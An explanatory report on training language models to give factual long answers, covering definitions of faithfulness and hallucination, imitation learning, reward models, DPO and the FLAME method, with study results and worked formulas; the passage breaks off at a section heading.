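# Training language models to give factual long answers from demonstrations and human preferences

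## What makes a long answer factual, and how are models trained to write one?

Long-form question answering is the task of answering an open question with one or more paragraphs. A good answer to "How do jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" needs several sentences and several facts, whereas "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" needs only a name. Two good long answers to the same question may have little in common. Language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word, write such answers when people ask chat assistants open questions. They write false answers as fluently as true ones, and people who need to ask a question usually don't know enough to tell the difference.

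Much of the early research on the task used *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of about 272,000 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations that a small child could follow. The jellyfish question comes from there. The average answer is 130 words long, compared with two in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Fan and colleagues used the highest-voted reply to each question as its reference answer, which models are trained to reproduce and researchers use to score the models' answers. To be included, a question and at least one of its replies each needed at least two more up-votes than down-votes, which guaranteed only that somebody besides the author had read the thread and thought it appropriate.

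That is a low bar for truth, although the answers are better than it suggests. Fan and colleagues judged that 94.5% of a random sample of 500 fully addressed the question. Each question also comes with a support document, about 860 words of passages from a web search, but only 65% of the documents in the sample contained the complete answer. For the rest, a model that reproduced the reference answer perfectly would be writing things its document did not contain. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) checked 300 of the validation questions, which ought to test a model on new material, and found that 81% had a paraphrase among the training questions. ELI5 has stayed in use, and the experiments in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) used 10,444 training questions from it.

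### Factuality, faithfulness and support

Suppose somebody asks why thunder comes after lightning, and a model has one web page to work from. According to the page, light from the flash arrives almost at once while the sound needs about three seconds for each kilometre, and lightning never strikes the same place twice. The model writes:

> You see the flash first because light travels much faster than sound. The thunder comes from air that the lightning heats so quickly that it expands with a bang. Lightning never strikes the same place twice.

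| Claim | Does the page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Light travels much faster than sound | Yes | Yes |
| Thunder comes from air that lightning heats and expands | No | Yes |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice | Yes | No (tall buildings take repeated strikes) |

A source supports a claim, meaning a single checkable statement, if it gives enough evidence for that claim. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test for support by putting "According to the source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. The proverb about lightning passes, as they intend, because they treat the quality of the source as a separate matter. The test only works on a claim that makes sense by itself. To apply it to "He was 25 years old", a reader first has to fill in who he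 was and when.

Faithfulness is how well an answer's claims agree with the text that the model received or cites, whether or not that text is right. Factuality is how well the claims agree with the facts. The answer about thunder falls short on both, for different reasons. Deleting the sentence about hot air would make the answer completely faithful but leave its factual errors in place.

Judging whether an answer is factual requires a standard for what is true. In *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) require literal truth about the real world, by roughly the standard of a scientific article or Wikipedia. They count a claim as false if it holds only within a belief system, such as an astrological claim about how friendly Libras are. They count "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so they score informativeness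 separately. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) prefer to avoid assuming a single global truth and ask whether a source that readers trust supports the claim. Factuality in this sense differs from faithfulness only in the source used for checking, which is a trusted reference work rather than whatever page the model had.

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that the source does not support. Researchers disagree about whether true but unsupported statements count. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. One of their news articles, about the race for mayor of London, never mentions the year, but its reference summary includes "2016", which is correct but still a hallucination by their definition. Maynez and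 colleagues would accept such additions where they improve a summary and keep it factual, though they found no consensus on this.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show where the standards of faithfulness and factuality differ. An answer fails both if it contradicts the reference or adds a false detail to a correct answer. If the added detail is true but missing from the reference, the answer is a hallucination by the standard of faithfulness but acceptable by the standard of factuality. The sentence about hot air is such a case, since the page neither supports nor contradicts it. A checker that does not separate unsupported claims from contradicted ones will penalize a model for adding true information that its source lacks. The definition may change again, as *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way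 Forward* (2026) proposes reserving the term "hallucination" for confident errors, so that an honestly hedged wrong guess would no longer count. Until the field agrees on a definition, a hallucination rate means little to a reader who does not know whether it includes true but unsupported claims.

Some papers use "faithful" in another sense, to mean that the cited source caused the model's statement. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a page that gives Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct, but if the model would have answered "Berlin" anyway and attached the page afterwards, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls it unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) uses the word the same way. From here on, this report uses "faithful" only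 to mean that a statement agrees with its source, whether or not the source caused it.

### Why long answers are harder than short ones

A long answer contains many claims. Min and colleagues had people break biographies written by three commercial systems of the time into single claims. The biographies were 110 to 155 words long and contained 26 to 41 claims each on average. Judging whole sentences would have been too coarse, because the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 claims, and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did not.

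Errors are also more common towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest this is probably because biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which the training text repeats often, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. A test with one-phrase answers can't detect this pattern.

A program can check a short answer such as "1968" by matching it against a reference, but a long answer has no single correct version to compare with. In the version of ELI5 that Krishna and colleagues used, a question has 12 reference answers on average, and one like "What causes traffic?" has many plausible answers, often in the form of analogies. Because a good answer can share few words with any of the references and a wrong one can share many, matching text is not enough to measure factuality.

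A long answer that mixes true and false claims is also hard to judge as a whole. An answer with nine true claims and one false one is not quite correct, but it is better than an answer with nine false ones, and a yes-or-no judgment treats them alike. Long answers are also judged on qualities that can conflict, such as completeness and conciseness. Experts weighed both in the justifications collected for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), which concludes that an overall score for an answer is not meaningful. The standard way of training models on human judgments still collects an overall verdict.

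### The training sequence

Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts a model to better predict each next word in a vast amount of text. The model gets most of its language ability and knowledge of the world from this stage, but pretraining doesn't teach it to prefer a true continuation to a common one.

The next step is imitation learning, also called supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning, in which the model trains to reproduce demonstrations, which are examples of people doing the task well. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. Each demonstration recorded which searches a person ran, which links they followed, which passages they quoted and what answer they then wrote. The pretrained model could not have used the browser without these records, because its earlier training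 data did not include the browser's commands.

It is cheaper to have the model write the examples. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, prompted a pretrained model called Gopher for tens of thousands of candidate answers with quotations, and trained only on those that people had rated highly. Either way, a model can learn from imitation what a good answer looks like and how to produce one, but not which of its own answers are bad. Nakano and colleagues also thought imitation was unlikely to lead far beyond human performance.

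To get feedback on the model's own answers, researchers have it write two answers to the same question and ask a rater to choose the better one. WebGPT's raters considered factual accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, and could record further annotations, but training used only their final judgment of whether one answer was better, worse or equally good overall. These comparisons can capture preferences that nobody could have written down as rules, but they don't reflect errors that the rater missed.

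Citations make answers easier to rate. Nakano and colleagues point out that judging the truth of an arbitrary claim is very hard, since the claim may be technical, subjective or vague, whereas judging whether quoted passages support it is much easier. Researchers can also spell out the procedure, so raters agree more often. But the rating then measures faithfulness to the sources, which stands in for factuality only as far as the sources are right. Menick and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true", and they tried to narrow the gap by telling raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. That instruction mixes the two standards, and it helps only with errors a rater can already recognise.

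The last stage of training needs scores for far more answers than people can read, so researchers train a reward model on the raters' comparisons. The model gives each answer a single score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. It can score answers that nobody has rated, but it is trained to predict raters' preferences, so it also fails to penalize the kinds of errors they miss.

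Optimisation then uses the score in one of two ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts the answering model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-n samples several answers from the unchanged model, 64 in the largest WebGPT system, and keeps the one with the highest score. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the answering model on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Optimisation favours answers that the reward model scores highly, whether they are true or only convincing. If it goes on too long, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Nakano and colleagues added a penalty to their reinforcement learning to keep the model from drifting too far from the one trained by imitation.

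The stages can be repeated. Menick and colleagues did so many times, each time collecting ratings on answers from their current best models. Search agents now also learn from verifiable rewards, which Khan and Bhuyan describe as rewards for getting the answer right. These suit questions whose answers a program can check. A program can't check an explanation of thunder in this way, so training for long answers still uses human judgment or some substitute for it.

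### Falsehoods that training encourages

The proverb about lightning is false but very common in writing, so a model that had learned its training text perfectly would still tend to produce it. Lin and colleagues call such errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely given the model's training text. Their examples include the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

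Other errors occur because the model learns its training text badly. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered 14,812, but the correct product is 152,643. The training text doesn't encourage that answer; the model had failed to generalise from the arithmetic it had seen. Nakano and colleagues call such errors non-imitative falsehoods and include most hallucinations among them, in the narrower sense of false statements that look plausible at a glance.

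The two kinds of error call for different remedies. A bigger model with more data should make fewer errors of the arithmetic kind, because it learns its training text better. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues expected it to repeat popular misconceptions more often. The two kinds are harder to tell apart in a given case than to define. Lin and colleagues built part of their test by discarding questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, and they acknowledge that models may get some of the remaining questions wrong because of odd wording, not because of a belief in the training text.

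Nakano and colleagues define imitative falsehoods a little more broadly, as false statements that the training objective encourages even with unlimited data and computing power. By this definition, later stages of training can also introduce imitative falsehoods. A model can learn the proverb about lightning from demonstrations whose writers believe it, or from a reward based on raters who prefer answers that include it. A model that looks things up can still repeat misconceptions, because some web pages contain them. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, WebGPT drew on an unreliable page and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

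## Does imitating good answers teach a model to be accurate or to guess?

Demonstrations can teach a model to write false answers even when every demonstration is true. Researchers usually credit this argument to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who made it in a 2023 talk released as the UC Berkeley podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he treated a pretrained model as a store of facts and fine-tuning as learning to turn those facts into answers. If the model has "sci-fi" stored as the genre of *Star Wars*, a demonstration that gives this answer teaches it to report what it knows. But if it doesn't have "Solo" stored as the name of the film about Han Solo, a demonstration that gives that title teaches it to produce a title without knowing one.

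Suppose a writer answers 100 questions correctly and the pretrained model knows 60 of the answers. For each of the other 40, it can only narrow the answer down to, say, ten equally plausible names. In imitation learning, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the writer's answer. If it spreads its probability evenly over the ten names, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. If it puts half its probability on "I don't know", each name gets a twentieth and the loss rises to ln 20, or about 3.0. Because the writer never wrote "I don't know", training pushes the probability of that response towards zero.

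If the trained model is then given 100 new questions of the same kind, of which it again knows 60, it answers all 100 as confidently as the writer did. It gets the 60 right and about four others by luck, and the roughly 36 wrong answers look just like the right ones. A model that answered only what it knew would have given 60 right answers and no wrong ones. The writer knew all 100 answers and was right to be confident, but the model copied that confidence without having the knowledge.

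The reverse happens when the writer knows less than the model. If a cautious writer answers "I don't know" to 30 of the questions, and the model knows the answers to 15 of them, training teaches it to withhold 15 correct answers. Leo Gao (2021) had already described both errors in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, and noted that one model can make both if the writer knows more than it does in one field and less in another. He thought overconfidence was the more dangerous error, because a model that lacks some of the writer's information will guess without any sign that it is guessing.

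Writers can't easily match their answers to the model's knowledge, because they don't know what the model knows. Demonstrations that suit one model also may not suit another. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more. Gao considered giving the model everything the writer knew, but thought this generally impractical because people rely on a lot of knowledge they never write down. WebGPT's demonstrations partly did this by including the passages the writer had quoted.

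### Questions the model cannot answer

Schulman's argument is about what a model does when it lacks the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones, which gave a score for how unfamiliar the question was. They then trained three models on the following targets:

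- the correct answer to every question
- the correct answer to familiar questions and "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones
- the same number of "I don't know" targets, spread over questions regardless of familiarity

On new questions, the model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The model trained to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often instead. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" targets, but scattered. Familiarity did not affect its replies, so it withheld answers to questions it could have got right. The last two models behaved differently because only one had its "I don't know" targets matched to questions it couldn't answer.

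Kang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning a "blind guess", the one prediction that minimizes the total training penalty over all the unfamiliar examples. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, they made B the correct option for half of the unfamiliar training questions and C for the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the trained model's predictions drifted towards an even split between B and C. The unfamiliar demonstrations therefore determine what form the model's errors take. If they give exact dates for obscure people, one should expect the model to invent exact dates for other obscure people.

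### Facts the model already knew

A stronger claim is that learning unfamiliar facts also makes a model worse at questions it could previously answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on a version of Google's PaLM 2, using short questions about facts such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model already knew, they wrote ten different prompts for each question, each with four example questions and answers, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples from each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, as happened for 36% of the questions. They sorted the rest by how reliably the model answered correctly. In the top group, which held 24% of the questions, the model's most likely answer was correct with every prompt.

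They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and measured accuracy on questions that none of the sets contained. Across these runs, a simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

A model that learned a training set of only known facts would score about 44% by this formula, and one that learned only unknown facts would score about 29%.

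The harm appeared only with longer training. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned few of the unknown facts. If training stopped there, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned all the training facts, and the unknown ones had clearly reduced its accuracy on other questions. Training on unknown facts alone for that long left it able to answer only 56% of the questions it had known most reliably, compared with 96% at the earlier stopping point. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question that were absent from training, so learning where one place is could make the model answer wrongly about who founded something else.

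Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to answer without knowledge. Facts the model has already seen can also do harm if they were rare in pretraining. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) trained a small artificial model in which every fine-tuning fact was true and had appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the facts repeated most often in pretraining gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the rarest.

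They suggest that a model can answer a question either from what it has stored about the subject or by a shortcut from the type of question, and that training on obscure facts encourages the shortcut. For example, the model can guess "actor" when asked for somebody's occupation, without using the person's name. To test this on Llama, they built two training sets with the same three answers ("USA", "soccer" and "actor"), one about well-known subjects and the other about obscure ones, then tested on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. The model trained on obscure subjects also paid less attention to the subject's name. Both models still did far better than the pretrained model, which scored 20.1% when prompted without examples, so the model learned something useful about the task even from the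 worse training set.

These two studies seem to disagree about which facts make the best demonstrations. In most of Ghosal and colleagues' comparisons, the better-known half of the data worked at least as well as all of it. Gekhman and colleagues got their best results from facts the model got right only some of the time (43.6%, against 40.5% for facts it always got right). The disagreement may be small, because these two groups are the best known in Gekhman's data and make up 47% of the questions, so a better-known half would contain many facts of both kinds.

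In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirm on newer models that fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew. Their results also cast doubt on a habit of guessing as the cause. They trained three models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93% while it learned the format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Its accuracy stayed level when they left out the unknown facts.

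They then taught the model invented facts about subjects with names that resembled real ones, such as the city-like "Bergadena", and about subjects named with random strings of characters. The facts about name-like subjects caused forgetting, which grew with the number of subjects, but a million facts about random strings caused almost none. If the model were learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should have caused similar forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. This fits an earlier result, cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that learning a new fact made its answer more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

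This doesn't refute Schulman, whose argument concerns questions that the model never got right. This experiment counts an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning and wrong afterward. Kang and colleagues' experiments test his argument better, and they support it. Imitation probably has two separate effects, teaching the model to guess when it doesn't know the answer and, if training goes on long enough, disrupting some of what it knew.

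Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", in a set where half the facts were unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas the model trained without this change answered everything and got 43.0% right. Across all the questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers from 43% to about 36%. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses, but others must have been facts that the model knew but no longer gave.

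### From single facts to paragraphs

Most of this evidence comes from questions that can be answered in a few words, and it only partly applies to long answers. A model asked where a town is either gives the location or doesn't, but a model writing a biography also decides how many claims to make. It can therefore avoid guessing by writing less, without refusing to answer, and short-answer tests can't measure this.

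Filtering out what a model doesn't know is harder for long answers than for short ones. A short question can be dropped from the training set if the model doesn't know its answer, but a long demonstration mixes known and unknown claims. If a biography contains 30 claims and the model has an independent 90% chance of knowing each, it knows all 30 only about 4% of the time, so dropping every demonstration with an unknown claim would remove about 96% of such biographies. Replacing the whole answer with "I don't know" would waste the 27 or so claims that the model did know, and Kang and colleagues point out that writing versions with only the unfamiliar parts removed can be expensive. Gekhman and colleagues say that filtering still needs testing on long text.

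Ordinary training may also do less damage to existing knowledge, since the model sees varied instructions for a few passes and doesn't memorize thousands of bare facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, which pairs general instructions with answers written by another model. Its accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below where it started, though 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any of their runs.

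In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of restricting demonstrations to what the model already knows, using two recent small models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. On two tests of factual errors in long answers, biographies and WildHalu, training on the restricted demonstrations could reduce false claims while largely preserving the models' other abilities. The most effective method kept a claim only if the pretrained model could recall it consistently.

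Kang and colleagues found that the mismatch can also arise in the reward model. For biographies and plot summaries, they trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5 and another on answers from Llama 2 7B, the model they wanted to improve. An automatic checker scored both sets, adding two points for each true claim and subtracting three for each false one. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers greatly overestimated the scores of answers on unfamiliar subjects, probably because its training data included high scores for claims it could not assess. The one trained on Llama's answers, which mostly had low scores on such subjects, did not overestimate.

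After imitation alone, 47% of the claims in the biographies and 45% of those in the plot summaries were true. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 53% and 54% with the GPT-3.5-based reward model, and to 64% and 80% with the Llama-based one. The two reinforcement-trained models made about the same number of true claims, but the one trained with the Llama-based reward model made fewer false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the imitation-trained model described a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The best model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth. Each of these models was trained for a single kind of writing, whereas an assistant has to handle every kind of request.

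### FLAME: training on the model's own answers

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) addressed that more general case, starting with a pilot study on biographies with Llama 2 7B. The pretrained model wrote one set of training biographies alone and another with retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval raised the share of true claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. But the model trained to imitate the biographies written with retrieval got 35.7% of its claims right, compared with 37.9% for the model trained to imitate its own unaided biographies.

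A gap of 2.2 points on 183 test biographies is small, but the gap was much larger with DPO. When the preferred biographies were written with retrieval and the rejected ones without it, only 23.5% of the model's claims were true, and it made 34.9 false claims per biography. When both came from the model's own biographies, chosen according to an automatic fact-checker, 41.6% of its claims were true. Lin, Gao and colleagues concluded that rewarding a model for resembling a better-informed writer makes it invent the details that such a writer would have supplied.

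Ordinary fine-tuning on varied instructions had a similar effect. Llama 2 70B was trained to imitate the best human answers to 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. Before this training, with five example biographies in its prompt, the model wrote biographies that averaged 15.3 true and 13.5 false claims. Afterward, without the examples, it averaged 21.1 true and 26.8 false claims. The different prompts make the comparison imperfect, but the fine-tuned model added 5.8 true claims and 13.3 false ones, so fewer than a third of the additional claims were true.

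Their method, FLAME, changes the demonstrations only for instructions that call for facts. The fine-tuned model sorts the instructions, classing "Please give me a brief history of coffee" as fact-seeking but not a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For instructions that don't seek facts, the human answers remain the training targets. For each fact-seeking instruction, the researchers prompt the pretrained model with the five most similar instructions in the collection and their human answers, and it writes ten answers. The researchers use these as the training targets without checking whether they are true.

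Next, in the preference stage, the imitation-trained model writes several answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions and scores how well each answer follows the instruction. The best and worst answers form a preference pair. Fact-seeking instructions also get a second pair. A separate program splits each answer into claims, checks them against retrieved text and calculates the share that are correct. The answer with the highest share is preferred and the one with the lowest is rejected. The researchers discard this second pair if its answers differ by more than half a point, on a five-point scale, in how well they follow the instruction, because the model might otherwise learn that accurate answers are unhelpful. DPO then trains the model on both kinds of pair together.

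The table gives the published results for the 70B model. The percentages are the share of claims that an automatic checker judged true in biographies and in answers to two sets of mixed fact-seeking instructions (Alpaca Fact and FAVA). The win rate is how often a judging model preferred the answers over those of the standard sequence on 805 general instructions.

| Training | True / false claims per biography | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
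|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human answers | 21.1 / 26.8 | 44.7% | 38.6% | 54.4% | 27.1% |
| The same, then helpfulness pairs (standard sequence) | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| FLAME imitation | 19.9 / 19.5 | 49.5% | 41.4% | 54.2% | 29.1% |
| FLAME imitation, then helpfulness pairs | 24.0 / 28.7 | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% | 50.4% |
| FLAME imitation, then both kinds of pair | 25.9 / 28.5 | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% | 51.2% |

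The full method beat the standard sequence by 5.6 points on biographies, with 4.0 points from changing the demonstrations and 1.6 from the factuality pairs. On the other two sets, the factuality pairs contributed more than the new demonstrations did, and on FAVA the new demonstrations made no difference until the preference stage. So the knowledge mismatch in imitation explains only part of the problem, and probably a larger part for biographies, where answers consist almost entirely of specific facts.

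FLAME's precision on biographies stayed below the 53.1% that the pretrained model reached when prompted with examples, although FLAME made many more true claims. It seems to have learned to write less about subjects on which its knowledge was limited. Asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a fairly short one. Both wrote long and mostly correct biographies of the better-known Ji Sung.

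The claim that the method does not reduce helpfulness rested on a win rate of 51.2%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent reproduction in which the factuality gain held up but the win rate was 37.7%.

### Where new facts and answer form come from

One objection to training a model on its own answers is that it can't learn anything from them. Demonstrations are used because the pretrained model doesn't yet answer questions well, so its own text seems a poor source of improvement.

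The objection has some merit when applied to the form of an answer. Lin, Gao and colleagues trained one version only for factuality in the imitation stage, and its answers won 48.1% of comparisons against the version trained on human answers. FLAME's mixture won 51.2%. Human answers evidently teach something about following instructions that the model's own answers don't. However, human answers also influence the model's own answers in FLAME, because the model wrote them with five human answers in its prompt. It can copy their structure and tone while drawing on its own facts.

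A model can also learn the form of good answers without learning many new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues let training change only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between words, the model learned the question format almost perfectly but only 1% of the unknown facts. It also kept 93% accuracy on known facts outside the training set. On Alpaca, the same restriction lowered quality slightly. A judging model preferred its answers 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 38.8% for the pretrained model.

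A model can also become more accurate without learning new facts. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, training a model on facts it got right only some of the time raised its accuracy on other such facts to 69.9%, about ten points higher than training it on facts it always got right. The model already had the knowledge and became better at producing it.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts while making it forget fewer old ones than usual. Kaplan and colleagues used a method called self-distillation. They first trained a model briefly on known facts and froze a copy of it, then penalized the model during further training when its predicted probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15. This result is for isolated facts with short answers. Even if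 it holds for paragraphs, a few thousand demonstrations can add only a tiny fraction of what people ask about, so retrieval is a more practical source for facts the model didn't learn in pretraining.

The more serious weakness of a model's own answers is that they contain its mistakes. In the FLAME pilot, about 60% of the claims in the training biographies the model wrote unaided were false, yet training on them still produced a slightly more accurate model than training on more accurate biographies. This is good evidence that the mismatch matters, but it would be better to remove the errors if that could be done without adding anything unfamiliar.

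In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models reason through questions from ELI5 and answer them, checked each step of the reasoning against web searches, and used GPT-5 to rewrite the answers without the material from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000, the average share of supported claims rose from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing to what the model had already written. Training on the rewritten answers raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five tests of long answers from 65.6 to 69.1, on a scale that rewards both accuracy and making enough true claims. The model also learned to label its reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable, so the gain can't be attributed to the cleaner answers alone.

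Becker and colleagues compared checking claims against outside evidence with checking whether the model recalls them consistently, and the consistency check gave larger gains. But it can miss false claims that the model has read often. A model that has read thousands of times that lightning never strikes the same place twice will recall it consistently, so the claim would stay in the demonstrations unless it was checked against outside evidence.

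## How does a reward model turn human comparisons into a training signal?

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't present it as true in half of its answers. Human comparisons can teach the model to choose among the claims it has read, provided that raters notice the misconception. A reward model converts the raters' judgments into numbers that a training algorithm can optimise.

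### From a comparison to a loss

Nakano and colleagues started from their imitation-trained model and removed its last layer, which normally produces a probability for each possible next word. They then trained the network to read a question and an answer with its references, and to output a single number. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two answers to the same question, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

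P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%.

The training loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the rater's verdict:

loss = −[v ln P + (1 − v) ln(1 − P)]

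Here v is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and one half for a tie, which Nakano and colleagues treated as a 50% preference.

Suppose a rater compares two answers about thunder. Answer A is accurate, and answer B adds the false claim that lightning never strikes the same place twice. The rater chooses A, but the reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.0. The difference is −0.6, so the model's predicted probability P that the rater prefers A is 0.35, and the loss is −ln 0.35, or 1.04. The slope of the loss with respect to A's score is P − v, where v is 1 because the rater chose A. That slope is −0.65, and the slope for B's score is +0.65, so a training step pushes A's score up and B's down with equal force. If the model had given A a 95% chance, the force would have been only 0.05, so training concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong. If the rater had called the answers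 equal, v would have been 0.5, and a force of 0.15 would have pulled the two scores together.

This step does not record why the rater chose A or how strongly they preferred it. Nakano and colleagues tried training the reward model to also predict some of the raters' other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on new comparisons.

The score has no absolute meaning because the formula uses only differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a question changes none of the predictions, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the optimal model either. So no particular score separates true answers from false ones. If all the available answers to a question are false, one of them still gets the highest score.

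### Three ways to use the comparisons

Best-of-n samples n answers from the starting model, written π₀ below, and returns the highest-scoring one, so each question takes the computing power to generate n answers instead of one.

Reinforcement learning changes the answering model itself, so that it needs only one attempt. The objective is to maximise the average, over the trained model's own answers y, of

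r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2, an answer that has become 100 times as likely as before loses 0.2 × ln 100, or 0.92 points. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far a model has drifted from its starting point, and its unit is the nat. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps it from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones.

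This objective has an exact solution, although a real training run only approximates it:

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant for each question that makes the probabilities add up to one. For any two answers, the solution multiplies their original odds by e raised to the score difference divided by β. With β at 0.2, a one-point lead multiplies the odds in favor of the better-scoring answer by 148.

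DPO starts from the same solution but skips the reward model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the two models:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β ln Z

Z is very expensive to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the preference formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same question, so β ln Z cancels. If W is the answer the rater preferred and L the one the rater rejected, the loss becomes

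loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(W)/π₀(W)) − β ln(π(L)/π₀(L)))

where σ is the logistic function. Training can lower this loss directly by making W more likely and L less likely, relative to the starting model. At the outset the two models are identical, the difference is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.5, doubling the probability of W and halving that of L raises the predicted preference to two thirds and lowers the loss to 0.41.

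Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning on summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to those from reinforcement learning in 58% of comparisons. These were judgments of overall quality, and the study did not measure factuality. DPO is also much simpler to run, because it trains on a fixed set of pairs and doesn't sample new answers. However, the pairs can't include errors that the model starts to make only during training.

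### One score for many claims

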